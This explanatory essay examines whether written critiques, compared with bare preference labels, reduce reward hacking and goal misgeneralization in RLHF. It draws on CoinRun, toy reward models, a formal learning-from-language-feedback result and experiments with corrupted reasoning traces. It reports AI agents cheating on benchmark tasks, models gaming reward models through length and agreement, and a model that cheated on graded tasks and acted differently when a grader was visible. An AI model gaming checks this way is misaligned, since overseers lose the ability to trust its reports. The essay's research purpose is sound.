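# Do written explanations in feedback reduce reward hacking and goal misgeneralization?

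## Preference labels, critiques and two ways training goes wrong

Large language models first learn to predict text, mostly from the web. Developers then train them further to answer questions and behave acceptably, and much of this training relies on people or other models judging what the model writes. Usually, a reviewer reads two outputs and picks the better one without giving a reason. This choice is called a preference label. The reviewer could also write a critique, which states what is wrong with a particular output and why. Critiques cost more to collect, so it matters whether they improve training in ways that labels don't, and in particular whether they change which goal a model learns. A model can satisfy its reviewers throughout training and still learn a goal they did not want.

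### How a preference label trains a model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small added layer that outputs a single number for a piece of text.

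An early large-scale case comes from OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid labelers to compare pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. To learn from such data one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B:

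$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The formula comes from assuming that each output has a hidden positive strength, written as $e^{r}$, and that A wins with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change any prediction.

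Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the labelers' choices. For each pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, which is about 0.69 when the scores tie and 0.13 when the chosen output leads by 2. Each update raises the chosen output's score and lowers the rejected one's, with larger changes where the prediction was worse.

The reviewer's only contribution to this calculation is the choice between two texts. That choice carries at most one bit of information, and less when it was predictable. If a well-calibrated reward model already gives one text a 0.88 probability of winning, the label adds about half a bit on average. The judgements in the whole OpenAI dataset would fit in roughly 8 kilobytes. The summaries contain far more information, but they don't show which of their many differences the reviewer cared about.

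In the last step the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Stiennon and colleagues maximized

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. The fraction compares how likely the summary is under the model in training and under the model they started from, so the second term penalizes drift, and $\beta$ sets how heavily. The penalty is there because the reward model has only seen a certain range of summaries, and its scores outside that range may be worthless.

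### When the training signal is wrong

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Under this definition, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of reward functions meets this condition only if one of them is constant, meaning it rewards everything equally. Less trivial pairs do exist when the set of possible policies is finite.

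OpenAI's summarizer is an example of this. The team trained models with drift penalties of different strengths and asked labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse in the labelers' judgment, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human preference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists surface features that language models exploit in this way, including excess length, agreement with the user, formatting and an authoritative tone.

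The problem persists, although the best current models do much better than the rest. In late 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures don't show whether preference labels caused the cheating. TechRadar reports Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when the reward depends on a check they can pass without doing the work.

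### When the signal is right and the model learns another goal

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the feedback is correct. The model learns an unintended goal that fits the training feedback, and the difference from the intended goal becomes visible only in new situations.

The best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun, where the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent dodged and jumped as skillfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained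 agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline that switched at random among three rightward moves and got the coin just by bumping into it.

Every reward this agent received in training was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level. The coin and the right-hand end were confounded features, meaning that they always occurred together in the training data, so the feedback could not show which one mattered. Moving the coin is a deconfounded test because it separates the two features, and the agent's choice then shows which one it learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues ran another such test in a maze. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to pursue colour rather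 than shape, although its training did not favour either.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. This excludes other failures on new inputs, such as an agent getting stuck because someone flipped its view upside down. "Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the model represents a goal internally.

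More varied training data can greatly reduce goal misgeneralization, as it did in CoinRun when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. But data that distinguishes the intended goal from other goals is not always enough. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid world where monsters chased it and shields protected it. Training episodes were short and monsters were almost always around, so gathering shields was sensible. In longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. During training it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well enough that training did not correct it.

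Some writers use the two terms loosely. Wang and colleagues, for instance, list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Reward hacking requires correcting a wrong signal, but goal misgeneralization can occur even when the signal is right, if it is consistent with several goals. Training then needs something extra to choose between them.

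In RLHF, misgeneralization can also lead to reward hacking. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can learn the wrong features even when every label is correct. A language model that optimizes the resulting faulty scores is reward hacking. A language model can also misgeneralize when the scores are accurate throughout training. Better explanations of the labels might therefore help both in fitting the reward model and in training the language model.

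Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish by looking at a model's behavior. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. They leave open which failure caused this. The training may have included few harmful questions, so that the goal of giving an informative answer fit all the feedback the model got. But the labelers had instructions to put helpfulness first and might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback itself was at fault.

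### A summary with the wrong date

Suppose reviewers compare summaries of news articles, and in every training pair the better summary is more accurate, longer and more confident in tone. The reviewers care about accuracy, and their labels are all correct.

A toy reward model shows why that is not enough. The model scores a summary as a weighted sum of its accuracy, length and confidence, with weights $w_a$, $w_l$ and $w_c$. If the better summary in every pair leads by one unit on each property, the score difference is always $w_a + w_l + w_c$, and the loss depends only on this sum. Weights of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 1) all give the reviewers' choice a probability of 95%, so more labels of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

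The deconfounded test compares a short, hedged summary with the right date to a long, confident one with the wrong date. The toy model that weighs accuracy alone gives the correct summary a 95% probability of being preferred. The one that weighs length alone gives it 5%, and the even split gives it 27%. Gradient descent starting from zero raises the weights on accuracy, length and confidence equally, so the toy model would learn the even split. A real network has its own biases, which may well be worse. Langosco and colleagues expect the goals that models wrongly pick up to be easier to learn than the intended one, and counting words is much easier than checking a date against an article.

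Real data are rarely this badly confounded, but Stiennon and colleagues call length a confounding factor in judging summaries. They kept only posts whose human-written summaries fell in a narrow range of lengths, and their models still learned to write longer summaries. After controlling for length, people preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones about 5 percentage points less often, though most of the improvement remained. The reward model also leaned toward longer summaries. When labelers made an edit that both improved and shortened a summary, the largest reward model they tested this way preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans. Stiennon and colleagues suggested remedies for future work, including having labelers explain their preferences.

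If the reviewer adds that the losing summary is "worse because it gets the date wrong", a human colleague would understand that the choice was based on accuracy, not length or tone. The colleague could not learn this from any number of labels in which those features are confounded. But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the preference label, so it ignores the remark. What a model can learn from the remark depends on the method used to include it in training.

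### Three kinds of explanation

Experiments on "explanations" give models quite different kinds of text. The reviewer's remark about the date is a critique of the model's own output, and critiques are the direct subject here. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an early example, researchers collected 100 samples of human-written feedback on summaries and trained a model on refinements, which are summaries rewritten to address the feedback. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, against 44% for a model trained on the initial summaries (each ±5 points). This is evidence about summary quality, but it doesn't show which of several confounded goals the model learned.

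Other experiments use demonstrations that include reasons. For example, a demonstration might pair a good summary with a note that its writer checked the date because readers would plan around it. The model learns to imitate the reason along with the summary, and the reason explains someone else's good behaviour rather than a fault in what the model just did.

Document training is even less tied to individual outputs. Developers train a model on synthetic texts that state facts, values or reasons, before or alongside training on examples of behaviour. Such a text might argue at length that summaries should put accuracy before polish, without discussing any particular summary. If document training changes how a model generalizes, then models can learn reasons from text, which is encouraging for critiques. But a critique is a short remark about a single mistake, and it may not work the same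 way. Results from documents and demonstrations are therefore only indirect evidence about critiques.

One view is that critiques leave fewer possible goals for a model to learn than preference labels do, and so reduce both reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. The opposing view is that models learn the wording of explanations without the intent behind them, so a summarizer could learn to talk about checking dates while still aiming for length and a confident tone.

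## The case that critiques narrow down the intended goal

The group that trained a summarizer on refinements in 2022 argued for critiques a year later. They said that if a person only marks one attempt as better than another, the agent can't tell whether that attempt won because it reached the goal or because it ran to the right. This ambiguity misled the CoinRun agent. A person writing feedback can resolve it in one sentence by telling the agent that it should have gone to the goal. The agent then has a reason to go to the goal next time, wherever it is.

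They also expected critiques to help reduce reward hacking. Their method trains a model to imitate refinements, so it doesn't push the model to raise a score by any means available.

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* applies the argument to reinforcement learning in general. Suppose a judge likes a cake's shavings and ganache, wants far more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker learns that this cake beat one that scored 3, but may have to bake many more before finding out about the cherries. Scoring every step of the recipe wouldn't solve this, because the baker still couldn't tell from a number what went wrong.

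The lab's alternative, Feedback Descent, has an evaluator write feedback on each attempt and a language model revise the best attempts using that feedback. In a search for molecules that bind to a target protein, it needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulator runs than a specialized reinforcement learning method. That is good evidence that written feedback contains useful information. But all the learning happens in text the model reads, not in its weights, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from critiques in training.

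### Seven goals that fit every label

In the summary example, the better summary in every pair is more accurate, longer and more confident. The reviewers might care about any one of these features, any two, or all three, which makes seven possible goals. All seven predict every label, so more labels on pairs like these would not rule any of them out.

Suppose a reviewer adds "the date is wrong". Accuracy must then be part of the goal, which leaves four possibilities: accuracy alone, accuracy with length, accuracy with confidence, and all three. If the reviewer also writes "length and tone do not matter", only the first possibility is left.

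The toy reward model shows what this is worth on the deconfounded test, where the correct summary is the short, hedged one. Let each goal split a total weight of 3 equally among its features. As before, accuracy alone gives the correct summary a 95% chance of winning, and all three features give it 27%. Accuracy with one other feature gives it 50%, and any goal without accuracy gives it 5%. A learner that considers the remaining goals equally likely would do as follows:

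| Feedback | Goals left | Chance that the correct summary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 7 | 34% |
| Labels and "the date is wrong" | 4 | 56% |
| Labels, "the date is wrong" and "length and tone do not matter" | 1 | 95% |

Most of the improvement comes from the remark about length and tone, which few reviewers would think to write. The remark about the date, which is closer to a typical critique, gets the learner to slightly better than a coin flip. Similarly, ten confounded features allow 1,023 goals, and naming one that matters still leaves 512.

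People usually infer what a short critique leaves out without noticing that they do. When a colleague gives one reason for rejecting a draft, the writer assumes that it was the main reason and that the colleague would have mentioned any other serious problem. A model would get nearly the full benefit from the short critique if it drew the same inference, but not if it took the critique literally.

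Proponents often argue that a sentence can carry many bits of information, compared with at most one for a label. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this point with a robot arm. If an annotator always prefers that the arm pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one, the reward model may learn to value red instead of size.

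The example is sound. The labels can't show which goal is right because all seven goals predict the same choices. The bit count doesn't explain this, since picking one goal out of seven takes only about 2.8 bits and a dataset with tens of thousands of labels can hold far more. A critique helps only if it gives information about which goal is right, so a page of comments on spelling would not rule out any of the seven.

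The calculation also assumes that the learner will take "the date is wrong" as a remark about accuracy. A learner could instead conclude that only dates matter, or that summaries should avoid mentioning March. The 2023 argument's answer is that language carries human categories. People have refined language over thousands of years to cooperate, and language models have learned from enormous amounts of it. A model should therefore group a wrong date with wrong names and totals, and extend the remark to those cases as a person would.

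*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already suggested, more cautiously, that an agent might generalize better, and possibly in ways that people find easier to predict, if it represents its task in language. This is the most speculative step in the case for critiques. Even if a model correctly classifies both dates and names as facts, training on a remark about a date can change only how it handles dates.

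### A formal version

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically how feedback can rule out goals. A learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives written feedback, but never sees the reward between 0 and 1 that the action earns. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a text that fully determines the reward and feedback for every action. In the summary example, "the reviewer cares only about accuracy" could be part of such a text.

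The learner also has a verifier, which takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns a penalty from 0 to 1. The penalty is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. A penalty of 0 doesn't prove that the hypothesis is true, much as passing a unit test doesn't prove that a program is correct.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose probability of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner guesses heads and the feedback is "match", the probability can't be 0. If the feedback is "miss", all three values remain possible. But if the feedback adds that the coin seems to favour tails, the verifier can reject 0.5.

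The feedback helps more when it resolves uncertainty about reward quickly. Xu and colleagues measure this speed with the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the largest number of actions a learner can take while hypotheses that fit all the feedback so far still disagree about the reward of each new action.

More exactly, an action $a$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ that satisfies

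$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O \sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i, O, \eta)\big] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big) \le \epsilon^2$$

also satisfies $|r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| \le \epsilon$. Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the distribution of feedback on $a_i$ if $\eta'$ is true, $\ell$ is the verifier's penalty, and $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest expected penalty that any hypothesis could get on that feedback. The sum measures how badly $\eta$ explains feedback that $\eta'$ generated. If $\eta$ explains it almost as well as possible, the two hypotheses must nearly agree on the reward for $a$. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action fails this condition relative to the ones before it, for some fixed tolerance of at least $\epsilon$.

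The main example is a problem whose solution has $L$ steps, with $S$ options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table below gives the order of magnitude for 10 options and 5 steps.

| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension grows as | 10 options, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $S \times L$ | 50 |
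| The first wrong step and its correction | $L$ | 5 |
| The complete correct solution | constant | 1 |

A learner told only "right" or "wrong" has to search through 100,000 whole solutions. If it is told where the first mistake is, it can find the correct first step in about ten attempts, then move on to the next, taking about 50 attempts in total. With corrections, it needs about one attempt per step.

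"The date is wrong" resembles feedback on where the mistake is, and "it should be 12 March" resembles a correction. The table doesn't include preference labels. The right-or-wrong mark applies to a single output, and Xu and colleagues discuss comparisons separately without computing a dimension for them. Comparisons would hardly help in this problem, though, because two wrong solutions both earn 0, so comparing them would only let the learner test two solutions at once.

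The paper also proves, more generally, that if the verifier can detect every difference in reward from the feedback, the dimension is no larger than the corresponding measure for learning from the reward itself. Under that condition, richer feedback can't make the problem harder by this measure.

To turn the dimension into a guarantee, they designed an algorithm called HELiX. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts. Its regret, meaning the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action, is at most of order

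$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

after $T$ attempts, ignoring some logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that differ in a way the verifier can detect. Since this grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. For the four kinds of feedback in the table, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 316, 7, 2 and 1.

A small dimension guarantees that HELiX will learn quickly, but a large one doesn't mean that learning must be slow. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the feedback reveals the best action while the rewards could be anything, so the dimension is infinite even though the problem is trivial.

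### From the theorem to training

The theorem assumes that the learner interprets the feedback correctly. Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, play Battleship and Minesweeper with up to 20 moves per game. HELiX prompted the model to list several hypotheses and score possible moves under each. The model earned more reward this way than when it reasoned through one hypothesis per move. So without HELiX, it did not make full use of the feedback it had, though current models may well do better.

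The intended goal must also be among the learner's candidates. Suppose the reviewers really want summaries that don't embarrass the people they mention, but the learner's candidate goals cover only accuracy, length and tone. Critiques would then steer it towards whichever of these wrong goals fits them best.

Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, in the sense that the true hypothesis has the lowest expected penalty. Random mistakes are acceptable because they average out, but systematic mistakes add to the loss on every attempt. If the verifier's average error is $\Delta$, the bound grows by a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per attempt, so an error of 0.01 can add about 0.1 each time.

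Even if all of this holds, the theorem is about learning in context. HELiX has an explicit list of hypotheses and crosses off the ones that don't fit. Gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce a loss, without keeping such a list. The theorem doesn't imply that training on a loss that uses the critique would make the weights encode the one goal that survives elimination.

A deeper problem is that HELiX can achieve low regret without identifying the intended goal. A summary that is accurate, long and confident is the best action under all seven goals, so HELiX would write one and stop exploring, with no regret and possibly without having ruled out any of the goals. The best summary would depend on the goal only later, perhaps when an article leaves a date unclear and the summarizer has to sacrifice either accuracy or its confident tone. Following the wrong goal then would be goal misgeneralization,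 which a guarantee of low regret in training can't rule out.

In one respect, though, the case for critiques is stronger than the theory implies. The theory's learner chooses its own actions, so it could write a short summary and see the result. A reward model trained on a fixed set of confounded pairs can't run that test.

### Could better-chosen labels do the same job?

Developers could avoid confounded pairs by showing reviewers the two summaries from the deconfounded test and asking for an ordinary preference label. In the toy model, one label for the correct summary raises the probability that the goal is accuracy alone from about 14% to 40%, and six such labels raise it to 96%.

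The time this takes compares reasonably well with critiques. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that labelers need about three times as long to write language feedback as to give a preference. Six labels therefore take about as long as two critiques, if someone has already prepared the pairs. A small share of such pairs may be enough, since placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

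Labels can also measure trade-offs that a critique tends to oversimplify. A reviewer might care about accuracy a lot and length a little. By varying how much longer the inaccurate summary is, developers could estimate how much extra length would make up for the inaccuracy. If the reviewer instead wrote "length does not matter" in a critique, that would be false. To show that a feature has no weight, developers could use pairs that differ only in that feature and record ties. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) allows for ties when a language model compares pairs of runs through a maze. If the model has no preference, the dataset records equal probabilities for both runs.

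The robot experiments of Hwang and colleagues give some support to this objection. Reward models that didn't use the reasons properly improved only marginally when the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000. Varying the tasks helped more. In a version with camera images, a reward model trained only on labels from a task where the larger cube was always red got 17% of comparisons right after the researchers swapped the colours. Training it on three more tasks, in two of which the larger cube was blue, raised this to 53%. Adding just one task with reversed colours made no difference.

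The best reply is that someone has to know which features to separate. In the summary example, this is easy because the example names all three. In a real dataset, the confounded features could include the number of bullet points, the reading level, the position of the main claim, or something nobody has a word for. Methods that select informative pairs automatically can choose pairs on which candidate reward functions disagree, but they can't separate a feature that none of those functions represents.

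Reviewers need much less foresight to write critiques than to build the right comparison pair. To write "the date is wrong", a reviewer only has to notice the date. A reviewer could also write "that was the only problem", which excludes every other feature at once, including those nobody thought of, as no single comparison can. More specific exclusions, such as "length and tone do not matter", still require the reviewer to think of length and tone, just as building the right pair does.

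This advantage is largest when developers don't yet know what is wrong with their data. Once they learn from critiques that reviewers keep objecting to dates, they can build pairs that separate accuracy from length and tone, and labels become competitive with critiques again.

### Do reviewers know their own reasons?

Stanford AI Lab argues that critiques take little extra effort because evaluators have "already done the reasoning" and only need to write it down. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) give reasons to doubt this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They proposed that people who explain a choice often don't consult any memory of how they made it, and instead report the causes they judge plausible.

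In their best-known study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly all denied it had any effect.

Another of their studies is closer to reviewing text. Students watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent, who acted either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked him, and most rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them find the traits irritating. A reviewer who dislikes a hedged tone might similarly look for factual faults and sincerely report them as the reason for disliking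 the text.

People aren't always wrong about what influenced them, however. In an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, subjects read a job applicant's file and then reported how details such as good grades or a spilled cup of coffee had affected their opinions. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects on judgements of intelligence, but −0.31 with the effects on how much they liked the applicant. Observers who had never seen the file predicted both sets of effects about as well as the subjects did, which suggests that both groups relied on shared ideas about what affects such judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that reports will be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

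In the example with seven goals, critiques may be least reliable where they would narrow down the goal most. A wrong date is easy to notice and a plausible reason to reject a summary, so "the date is wrong" is probably trustworthy. Length and tone are much more like the position of the stockings, so "length and tone do not matter" is probably less trustworthy. But that is the remark that cut four goals down to one.

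Later work is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and compared the weights participants said they gave each attribute with weights fitted to their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, so they weren't just guessing from common sense.

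The participants, however, had a list of the nine attributes. A reviewer reading two summaries has no such list and may not realize that length is an attribute. Giving reviewers a checklist might make critiques more accurate, but developers would then have to know the relevant features in advance, as they must to choose good labels.

A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the decision process itself. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help much here, because a reward model has to capture the causes of a reviewer's choices to predict future ones.

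However, the aim may not be to predict those choices. Suppose reviewers unknowingly favour long summaries but sincerely say that only accuracy counts. A model trained on their labels will learn the bias towards length. Their critiques are wrong about what influenced them, but may still accurately describe the standard they want applied, which is arguably the better goal for the model.

This defence has limits, because people will also invent reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. On 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Participants didn't object in 91% of these trials. One participant's explanation didn't express a standard anyone would want a model to learn. They had chosen an answer that linked the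 name "morning star" to Venus, but then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The setup was harder than normal critique writing because participants couldn't see both responses while explaining their choices. Some of their explanations also fit the response they had originally chosen, even though they hadn't reported the swap. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence of a considered choice. As one remedy, Wu suggests having annotators commit to explicit criteria before they choose.

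Preference labels have a version of the same problem, so leaving out explanations won't solve it if people often lack a settled preference. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

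Critiques at least make it possible to catch some of these errors. Anyone with the article can check whether the date is wrong, regardless of why the reviewer mentioned it, and developers can discard critiques that fail the check. A bare label gives them nothing comparable to verify. But confirming that the summary contains the error doesn't establish that the error decided the reviewer's choice, or that the reviewer would have accepted a short, hedged summary with the right date.

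## The case that models learn the wording of explanations and not their meaning

Even a true and complete critique helps only if training makes the model act on it. Skeptics doubt that training does this, because it rewards a model for producing likely text or getting a high score, and they argue that a model can do either by copying the form of explanations.

A generative reward model writes out its reasons along with its verdict. One of its training texts might read "Summary B is worse because it gets the date wrong: the article says 12 March, not 21 March." Only about five of these 18 words ("B", "date", "12", "21" and "March") depend on the summaries being compared. The rest would suit almost any critique, so a model can predict most of the text just by learning how reviewers write.

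To predict the other five, the model does have to check the article, but what it finds there need not affect its verdict. Let $x$ be the article and the two summaries, $y$ the verdict and $z$ the reason. The loss on the whole text is

$$-\log p(y, z \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(z \mid x, y)$$

The first term is small if the model picks the right summary. In the confounded training data the worse summary is always the shorter one, so counting words is enough. The second term is small if the model gives the reason a reviewer would give for that verdict, which requires finding the wrong date. A model that does both fits the data almost perfectly, even if the date had nothing to do with its choice. Asking for the reason before the verdict doesn't fix this, because the model can internally judge the shorter summary to be worse and then write a reason to match.

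Reinforcement learning can also reinforce bad reasoning. The reward applies to the whole output, including any reasoning before the answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, bad reasoning that precedes a right answer is reinforced as much as good reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) that prominent training recipes work this way. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, but did not score the content of the reasoning.

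A model could therefore fit its training data without acting on the reasons it gives. Whether training will produce such a model depends on what is easiest to learn.

### Ignored, unused or confined to familiar contexts

The skeptical view comes in three versions, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

The most extreme version of this argument is that the model ignores the content of explanations. It learns that a complaint follows a bad summary, and would have learned just as much if each complaint had been written about a different summary.

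A more moderate version is that the model learns the content as a fact but doesn't use it. If someone asks what the reviewers care about, the model answers "accuracy", but it still prefers long, confident summaries. This version would fit cases where researchers implant a belief in a model and the belief fails to steer its later training.

Alternatively, the model may act on the reason, but only in contexts like its training data. The summarizer might check dates in news articles but not in meeting minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a similar limit, though its example doesn't involve explanations. In August 2026, Anthropic reported deliberately training a version of its Claude model on the worst training environments it could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but, like the ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing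 when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. But narrow training can also have broader effects. The same article describes a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code began giving immoral advice on unrelated subjects.

### Corrupting the reasoning in the training data

Most of the direct evidence on whether the content of explanations matters comes from reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its answer. Researchers can corrupt the traces in the training data and test whether the model learns less.

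Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. They collected 4,618 correct traces on maths problems from a stronger reasoning model, then trained a separate copy of Qwen on each corrupted version of the traces. In some versions they replaced digits with random ones, which produced statements like "1+1=3". In others they shuffled, deleted or inserted steps. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

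| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

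Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its individual steps hardly does. Randomizing 70% of the digits lowered performance by only 4.3 percentage points, while shuffling the steps removed the entire benefit of training.

The case is weaker than it looks because the 4.3 points are nearly half of the 9.6 points that training on correct traces added. The averages are also noisy, since one of the four benchmarks has only 30 questions, and three of those account for 2.5 of the 4.3 points.

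A trace with 70% random digits still contains a lot of information about the right ones. A random digit is correct a tenth of the time, so the right digit appears in 37% of positions and each wrong digit in 7%. A model that learns the most probable digit will still learn the right one. When every digit is random, this signal disappears and the model learns to write nonsense, which probably explains the sudden collapse to 2.7%. On this reading, the model was averaging out errors in the content rather than ignoring it.

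Structure is different from wording, because shuffling the steps keeps almost every word but destroys the way one step follows from another, which is part of what an argument means. The phrases that make a text sound thoughtful mattered much less. When Li and colleagues deleted 67% of the steps, the trained model clearly learned the manner of reasoning without the benefit. It used such phrases 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored 53.5%, which was lower than the original model's score.

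### Explanations that belong to another problem

Random digits leave most of a trace intact, so attaching a valid trace to the wrong problem is a harsher test. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples had a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace listed the cells that a standard search algorithm had considered, with the number of steps to each cell and an estimate of the distance left. In the swapped version of the data, each maze kept its correct path but came with the trace of a different maze.

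A model trained only on paths solved 10.0% of new mazes. Training with correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and training with swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. On cave-like mazes, which can contain loops, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. None of the traces that the swapped-trace model wrote was valid for the maze it was solving.

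This is the best evidence that a model can benefit from explanatory text while ignoring its content. The extra text may help by giving the network more computation before it answers. Another experiment from the same paper fits the idea that the model learns whether to rely on the trace. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They infer that consistent traces help and don't need to be correct. Fine-tuning a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters gave largely similar results.

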